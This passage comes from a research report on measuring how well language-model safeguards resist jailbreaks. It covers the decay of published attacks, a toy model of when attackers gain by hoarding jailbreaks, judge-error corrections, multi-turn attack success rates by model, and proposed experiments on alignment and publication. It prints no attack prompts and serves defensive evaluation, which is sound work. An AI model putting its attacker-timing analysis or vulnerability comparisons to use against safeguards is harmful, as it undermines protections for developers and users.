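*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) reports that after its new attack was disclosed, older published attacks failed against the updated GPT-5.6 Sol. The new attack was much weaker but still sometimes worked. GPT-5.6 Sol was also newer than the models attacked first, so OpenAI may have made it more resistant for reasons unrelated to the disclosure.

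### Adding new attacks to the test

A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks goes out of date as new attacks are published. To add one, someone has to read the paper, write code for the attack and check that it behaves as described, which can take weeks or months. Fang and colleagues designed Jailbreak Foundry, a system that turns attack papers into code, to shorten this delay.

One AI agent reads the paper and writes a detailed plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan line by line and sends back corrections. After a limited number of rounds, the system runs the attack under the paper's conditions. If the success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, another agent looks for the cause and tries to fix it. The system then runs the finished attack through the same test as the others. Researchers can submit new attacks to a public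 leaderboard.

The attacks share most of their code, so adding one takes little new programming. Testers can also run a new attack on old models to tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better attack or a weaker model. Without that check, a developer could improve its safeguards every year and still appear to make no progress, because the attacks were improving too.

The system covers only text attacks and leaves out those that need access to a model's internal calculations. Its standard test runs even new attacks on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests from 2023 that developers have had years to train on. It also can't include unpublished techniques.

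### Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves

In 2023, members of one group on Discord asked others not to repost their prompts publicly because they wanted to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues found that this family of prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A catalogue of public jailbreaks therefore lists some techniques late and leaves out others, which may be among the most effective.

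An online essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that attackers may also be waiting for better models. A jailbreak is more valuable on a model that can do more, but it may stop working before that model arrives. The essay uses a toy model to show when waiting pays. Suppose an attacker waits Δ months before using a jailbreak, and the chance that it still works halves every *h* months. Suppose also that the harm or profit from using it grows by the same fixed amount in every τ months, the time in which AI capabilities double. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting is

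*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on estimates by the evaluation group METR of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. Waiting is then worthwhile if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than 4.3 × ln 2, or about three months.

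| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance that it still works | Expected value (using it now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

The half-life of a secret jailbreak is unknown, but the GPT-3.5 tests allow a very rough estimate for public ones. About 71% of the 55 forum prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time on the November 2023 version, eight months after the March version. If all of them were above 10% in March and fell below it at a steady rate, their half-life was about 4.6 months. At the current pace of AI progress, an attacker with such a jailbreak would do best to wait a little over two months before using it. A secret jailbreak should last longer, which would make waiting more attractive.

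If attackers behave this way, tests based on public techniques overestimate how well today's safeguards would hold up, and stronger attacks will appear when a model becomes worth attacking. A decline in new public jailbreaks would also be hard to interpret, because either better safeguards or more secrecy could cause it. Rapid patching may also discourage hoarding, because saved techniques have a shorter half-life when developers often find and block them.

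The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. The formula also leaves out some reasons to act now, such as needing the money or information today, or being able to use the jailbreak quietly many times before the developer notices. For long half-lives, it gives implausible answers. The essay mentions an estimate that secret software flaws typically survive for about five years. For a jailbreak with a five-year half-life, the formula gives a best delay of nearly seven years, and few attackers would plan that far ahead in a field that changes every few months.

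### Copied prompts, rebuilt attacks and neglected models

Whether a published jailbreak still works depends mainly on how closely the attacker copies it and whether the developer has responded:

| | Developer has responded | Developer has not responded, or cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reuse | Usually fails: from 67% to 10% on GPT-3.5, 0% on Llama 3.1 | Often works: 52–100% on DeepSeek-V3, little change on GPT-4 over seven months |
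| Mechanism reuse | Depends on the mechanism: from 0% to 94% on GPT-5.1 | Often works: 9 of 12 attempts on DeepSeek V4 Pro |

The right-hand column includes old copies of open-weight models and new models whose developers have not trained them against known attacks, so old prompts may work even on a recent release. They won't necessarily work on every open-weight model. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 to resist them before releasing it.

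In the cases in the left-hand column, attackers have to keep finding new wording or new ideas. The UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks fit this pattern, since only the ten-minute one used a publicly known vulnerability. Old prompts gave the expert little help with the later system, though the ideas behind them may still have saved some time.

None of these studies isolates the effect of publication. They followed jailbreaks that were already public, without a comparable group that stayed private. Developers can find jailbreaks in their own users' conversations, as Piet and colleagues' detector did, so they might have blocked many of these prompts even if nobody had posted them. Developers also changed their models in other ways between versions.

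Shen and colleagues' data provide the closest thing to a comparison. Between March and November 2023, the average success rate of prompts from the 11 large families fell by 85%. For 129 prompts from smaller families, it fell by 75%, from 64.4% to 16.2%, and three of those prompts still worked more than 80% of the time. Wider circulation may have helped OpenAI find and block the popular prompts. But all the prompts were public, and the popular ones may have been easier to block because they resembled one another.

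## Measurements that would settle the question

Most of the evidence so far consists of attack success rates. These depend on the model, but also on how many tries the attacker gets, whether the attacker can respond to a refusal, and how often the judge mislabels a response.

### Tries and turns

If an attack works with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *k* tries is

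1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published claim that an attack with an 89% success rate was more effective than one with a 31% success rate. The 89% rate was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the 31% rate was based on a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

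Chouldechova and colleagues also took plain harmful requests from Chu and colleagues' tests and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, with a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. An attack that gets many tries should therefore have to beat the plain request repeated as many times. Some of the requests were barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities.

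The number of tries needed depends on the model. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found that about three answers per request revealed most of the harmful behaviour they could observe in four small models. Three would be far too few for a well-guarded model, because an attack that works on 1% of tries would show up in three tries only about 3% of the time. Luo and Gowda note that strong alignment makes harmful answers rare, so estimates become unstable.

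Recording how many tries it takes to get a harmful answer to each request is more informative. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small models up to ten times, stopping at the first harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini gave a harmful answer to 52% of the requests, Llama 3.2 to 10% and Qwen3 4B to 7%. The other requests are known only to need more than ten tries. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, keeps such cases as lower limits instead of discarding them.

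Phi-3 Mini had given harmful answers to 43% of the requests by the fifth try and 52% by the tenth. If every request had had the same chance of success on each try, the figure would have reached about 68% by the tenth. The increase slowed because the easy requests succeeded first and left the hard ones, not because the model was resisting better. For the same reason, testers can't reliably predict the results of a thousand tries from the results of ten.

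An attacker who can adapt to the model's answers changes the picture even more. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report Cisco's tests of 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 470 attacks spread over several turns, in which the attacker could rephrase, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Success of single prompts | Success of multi-turn attacks |
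|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Nova 2 Lite was nearly twice as vulnerable as Gemini 3 Pro to single-prompt attacks, but Gemini 3 Pro was nine times as vulnerable as Nova 2 Lite to multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed almost equally vulnerable when the attacker couldn't adapt, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 when the attacker could.

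Whether the gap between two models grows or shrinks can depend on the unit. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 62, but the ratio fell from 8.3 to 6.6. Someone could use the same results to argue that multi-turn attacks increase the advantage of well-guarded models or that they reduce it.

Conley and Chang chose many of the prompts for their difficulty, and the two tests used unmatched sets of requests, so part of the change for some models may come from differences between the requests. They also give no error rates for the labels. In the cleaner comparison between the two Grok settings, turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, so a result means little unless the testers state the settings.

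### Correcting for the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error. Let *a* be the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, and *b* the share of real successes that it misses. If the true success rate is *θ*, the judge will on average report

*p* = (1 − *b*)*θ* + *a*(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives a correction that statisticians have used since 1978:

*θ* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

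*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the observed rate *p* for the language-model judge's false-positive rate *a* and false-negative rate *b*. FAR.AI's judge has *a* = 0.023 and *b* = 0.236, so the true rate is (*p* − 0.023) / 0.741. An observed rate of 5% corrects to about 3.6%.

At high rates the correction raises the figure instead, because missed successes outnumber false alarms. An observed 50% corrects to 64%. This judge's measured rate matches the true rate on average only when the true rate is near 9%. The judge therefore makes models look more alike than they are. After correction, an observed tenfold gap between 5% and 50% becomes nearly eighteenfold.

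The correction can only be as accurate as the error rates, which Timm and colleagues estimated from 354 real failures and 246 real successes. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the size of the labelled sample. With FAR.AI's figures, the true rate behind an observed 5% could be from about 1.2% to 5.5% even if the team had scored an unlimited number of attacks, and only more human labels would narrow that range.

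The problem is bigger for well-guarded models. The labelled sample included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after a second look the reviewers found no real jailbreaks among them, so nobody has measured how often the judge misses a jailbreak of those models. For the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues sampled equal numbers of responses that the judge had called successes and failures. In a run where most attacks fail, this sampling would make false alarms look more common than they are and misses look rarer.

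*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of error rates for every model assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues where this assumption fails, two models both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge reports harmful-answer rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because most of its errors are false alarms on the first model and missed harmful answers on the second.

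Recent estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used judges on the same two sets of human-labelled responses. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other, and counted 6% and 4% of the failed attacks as successes. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was among the weakest. On the set without plain refusals, about a third of the successes it counted were really failures. It also missed some real successes, which partly offset this error, so it would have reported a success rate of 26% where people found 22%.

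*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people 88% of the time on Mu's first set, but in this study its accuracy on answers to plain requests was as low as 45% for one model. The choice of responses probably explains most of the difference, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The result is therefore weak evidence of a judge's accuracy over all responses, but it is a serious reason to doubt the successes that judges report, since people found only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) to be harmful.

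False alarms also add up over repeated tries. If a model gives 100 harmless answers to a request and the judge has a 2.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%. The attack would then seem to succeed on about nine requests in ten, even though the model never gave a harmful answer. Real false alarms are not independent, but the effect does occur in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a comparison in which an attack that samples a great many answers had the highest reported success rate before correction and the lowest after it. Testers can guard against this by having people read the flagged answers, which should be few for a well-guarded model.

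When a judge reports no failures, the model may be safe, or the judge may be unable to recognise them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of AI agents that handle transactions, notes that such a result puts no limit on the true rate. To find out which explanation is right, people have to label some of the answers that the judge passed as harmless.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

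Measuring the attacker's effort avoids some of these problems, because it includes everything the attacker has to do before an attack works reliably. But it is unclear what to record when no attack works.

Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks, chosen at random from a large pool, and none succeeds. If the real share of working attacks in the pool were *r*, the chance of 1,000 failures would be (1 − *r*)^1,000, or about e^(−1,000*r*). That chance falls to 5% when 1,000*r* is about 3, so the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool work. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. The limit applies only to the pool the testers drew from, so a test of static attacks gives no upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success rate.

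The cost estimate on FAR.AI's leaderboard starts from an imagined attacker on a budget. The attacker takes attacks in random order and tries each on eight requests, dropping it if fewer than four work. Each survivor then faces a longer test of 103 requests in all, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because it is enough to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with a power of 80%. The estimated cost is

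price per attempt × attempts per attack × number of attacks tried × redundancy factor.

If a share *s* of attacks survive the first eight requests, the average number of attempts per attack is 8 + 95*s*. The number of attacks tried is the size of the pool divided by the number in it expected to pass both tests. Suppose an attempt costs two cents, one attack in ten survives the first eight requests, and 20 attacks in a pool of 1,000 are expected to pass both tests. The attacker then tries 50 attacks, averaging 17.5 attempts each, for a total of $17.50.

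Timm and colleagues include the redundancy factor because similar attacks count for less than distinct ones. Ten successes that overlap by half count as only 1.8 distinct ones, so the factor is 10/1.8, or 5.5. This raises the $17.50 to about $96. They reason that ten versions of one trick are only slightly easier to find than a single version. That is debatable for an attacker who draws from this same pool, who would find one of ten similar successes as easily as one of ten different ones. The reasoning makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection, which may not include the one trick that works.

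When no attack passes, the formula divides by zero, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three's figure of about three successes for the whole pool. This gives a lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The bound is the same with or without screening, whereas for the weaker models, skipping the screening and giving every attack the full test raises the cost 5- to 11-fold. The bound therefore seems to describe an attacker who tests everything in full, and one who screened cheaply might search just as thoroughly for much less.

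The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

Judge error also affects the cost, because it changes how often an attack must work to reach the 75% threshold. With the judge's average error rates, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes in the labelled sample and made no false alarms. At those rates, an attack that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average and fail the test. The judge can't miss a third of the successes for every attack, since ten expert attacks passed in biology against Grok 4.3. But judge error may account for some of the resistance that all four flagship models showed in biology. People could check this by reading the answers from attacks that narrowly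 failed.

### An experiment on alignment

To find out what alignment contributes, researchers need to vary it while holding the rest of the model constant. They could take one capable pretrained model and train four versions of it:

1. a version trained to follow instructions, with no safety training;
2. a version also trained to refuse plain harmful requests;
3. a version also trained on harmful requests disguised by known jailbreaks;
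4. a version also trained to reason about written safety rules before answering.

The rest of the training would be the same for all four versions. The team would train each version several times from different random starting points, because Chang and colleagues found that the best attack template can change even when only the order of the safety examples does. The team would then test every version twice, once without filters and once behind a fixed set of input and output filters.

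The test attacks have to be new to the models. Before training starts, the researchers should set aside whole families of attack, because removing only particular prompts would leave reworded copies in the training data. They could, for instance, train on role-play and encodings and test on multi-turn attacks. The filters must not learn from the test families either. The pretraining data probably contains public jailbreaks of every family, so some of the test attacks should be ones invented after that data was collected.

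Each version would face a fixed set of static attacks and a group of adaptive attackers, human and automated, who have equal budgets and do not know which version they are attacking. The researchers would record how much of the budget attackers use to find the first universal jailbreak. If a search fails, the amount used would count as a lower limit. They would also measure how often each version refuses harmless requests, since a model can resist jailbreaks by refusing everything. People would label a sample of answers from every version, with and without filters, so that the researchers can calculate separate error rates for each.

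| Result without filters | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The cost rises at each level, even for attack families kept out of training | Alignment itself makes models harder to jailbreak |
| The cost rises only for families used in training | Models learn to recognise known attacks |
| Static attacks fail more often, but the cost to adaptive attackers hardly changes | Alignment stops people who copy attacks, not people who develop them |
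| The cost hardly changes at any level | The advantage of well-guarded models comes mainly from filters |

The tests with filters would show how independent the two layers are. If each layer alone multiplies the effort a successful attack takes by ten, both together should multiply it by about a hundred when different attacks get past each layer, but by only a little more than ten when the same attacks get past both.

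An academic team could make this measurement on an open-weight model, but the results might not hold for the largest models. A leading developer could repeat it on its own model. OpenAI has already done something similar by letting SecureBio test a flagship model without its biology filters.

### An experiment on publication

Existing studies of jailbreaks over time lack a comparison group of techniques that stay private, which an experiment could supply. Red-teamers would develop several dozen new techniques and report them only to the researchers. The researchers would pair techniques that work about equally well on the same models after similar effort, then toss a coin to choose which one in each pair to publish.

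New teams of attackers would then look for a universal jailbreak before and after publication. Each team would get the general heading of one technique, such as "multi-turn attacks that use translation", and could read anything publicly available. In half the cases, that material would include the researchers' own technique. The two techniques in a pair should come under different headings, or publishing one would reveal part of the other.

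Researchers would run all of these measurements on both a frozen copy of the model and the live service. The frozen copy, including its filters, stays as it was before the catalogue was published, so any change in the effort needed to jailbreak it comes from the attackers. Results on the live service also reflect the developer's response. Developers would have to preserve frozen copies of hosted models, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has one.

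The following figures are invented and show possible costs on frozen copies:

| | Well-guarded model | Minimally guarded model | Robustness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups of techniques, before | $14,000 | $60 | 233 |
| Published techniques, after | $2,000 | $50 | 40 |
| Withheld techniques, after | $9,000 | $55 | 164 |

Publication cut the advantage about fourfold, which is the ratio of the withheld techniques' advantage after the experiment (164) to that of the published ones (40). The published techniques' advantage fell nearly sixfold, from 233 to 40, but part of that fall would have happened anyway. The advantage also fell for the withheld techniques, perhaps because better models had become available to help the attackers.

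The effect on the live service could be different. Suppose the developer of the well-guarded model learns from the published techniques and pushes their cost back up to $12,000, while the other three final costs match those on the frozen copies. The advantage would then be 240 for published techniques and 164 for withheld ones. Publication would have raised the advantage by almost half for anyone attacking the current model, compared with a fourfold cut for anyone attacking the old one.

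The possible results, always comparing published techniques with withheld ones, are:

| Advantage on frozen copies | Advantage on live services | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Catalogues wear down the best safeguards, and developers do not make up the loss |
| Falls | Stays level or rises | Attackers gain from publication, but developers repair the damage or more |
| Stays level | Rises | Attackers gain no more against well-guarded models than against others, and their developers learn from the catalogue |
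| Stays level | Stays level | Catalogues do not change the advantage |
| Stays level | Falls | Developers of minimally guarded models respond better, or a fix elsewhere has backfired |
| Rises | Any | Published techniques mostly help against minimally guarded models |

Researchers should always report the two costs separately, because the ratio can stay the same when both fall. They should also measure at several points, perhaps after a week, a month and six months, because a developer may eventually repair the damage but leave its users exposed for weeks before then.

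A third group of techniques, reported privately to developers but not published, would test private reporting, the strongest alternative to open catalogues. If private reports increased the effort needed to attack live services as much as publication did, developers would not need the public catalogue to improve their defences. If developers fixed the published techniques and neglected the privately reported ones, that would be good evidence that public pressure leads them to act.

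### How many trials it takes

Rare events need large samples. To tell a 2% success rate from a 4% one at the usual 5% significance level with a power of 80%, each arm needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 trials.

That assumes a perfect judge. With FAR.AI's judge, the two measured rates would be 3.8% and 5.3%, and telling them apart would take about 3,100 trials per arm.

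Trials of the same technique also tend to succeed or fail together. If each technique gets 20 trials and the correlation between them is 0.1, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Even with a perfect judge, the number of trials needed then rises from 1,140 to about 3,300, spread over some 165 techniques. Inventing that many new techniques is much harder than adding prompts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), from a different field, shows how to handle such data. It repeatedly resamples whole groups of related items and redraws the judge's error rates each time, so the final range reflects both sources of uncertainty. For jailbreaks, the groups would be techniques.

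The publication experiment measures costs, which vary even more. If search costs vary like random waiting times, detecting a fourfold change in the advantage takes about 54 independent searches for each combination of model, group and date. Frozen copies alone require eight combinations. At the prices in the invented example, these searches would cost about $2.1 million, nearly all of it for attacks on the well-guarded model. Detecting a twofold change would cost about four times as much. These are large sums for a university, but not for a leading developer or a government institute.

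### Leaks, choice and ethics

Some withheld techniques would leak, because an outsider might discover the same idea or a red-teamer might talk. If a quarter of them leaked and then behaved like published ones, a true fourfold effect would look like a 2.8-fold one. Researchers should search forums and repositories for the withheld techniques throughout the experiment. They should still analyse each technique in the group it was assigned to by coin toss, because the ones that leak are probably not typical.

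Testing an attack on a live service exposes it to the developer, who can read it in the logs and train against it. To prevent this, the developer could agree to keep the testers' traffic away from its safety teams, or the researchers could test the withheld techniques on live services only at the very end. Either way, the researchers need the developer's agreement to run live tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out closed models partly because harmful test requests often led to account suspensions, and partly because developers change such models without notice.

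The coin toss matters because people don't normally choose at random which jailbreaks to publish. They post ones that work especially well, that a developer has already fixed, or that a company has ignored. A comparison of today's public and private jailbreaks would therefore mix the effect of publication with the effect of how the jailbreaks were chosen. For example, if researchers mostly publish after a fix, public jailbreaks will look weak even if publication did nothing to weaken them.

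Publishing a working attack to see how much damage it does is hard to justify. The alignment experiment can avoid this problem by training models to refuse a harmless topic, so a successful jailbreak reveals nothing dangerous. This also works for the frozen copies in the publication experiment, but not for live services, whose users and safeguards are real.

For those, the researchers could use only techniques whose discoverers already planned to publish them, and randomise the delay before publication. Half might come out after 30 days and half after 120, with developers receiving all of them at the start. The experiment would therefore measure only what publication adds when developers have been warned beforehand.

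The experiment should exclude techniques that give real help with biological or chemical weapons. Published descriptions of the others could explain the mechanism without including complete prompts. Timm and colleagues similarly removed operational details from their public results, gave the companies a full version in advance, and offer it to governments and established security researchers on request. An independent board should be able to stop the experiment. If outsiders start using a withheld technique to cause harm, the researchers should report it to every affected developer at once, even though that spoils the comparison.
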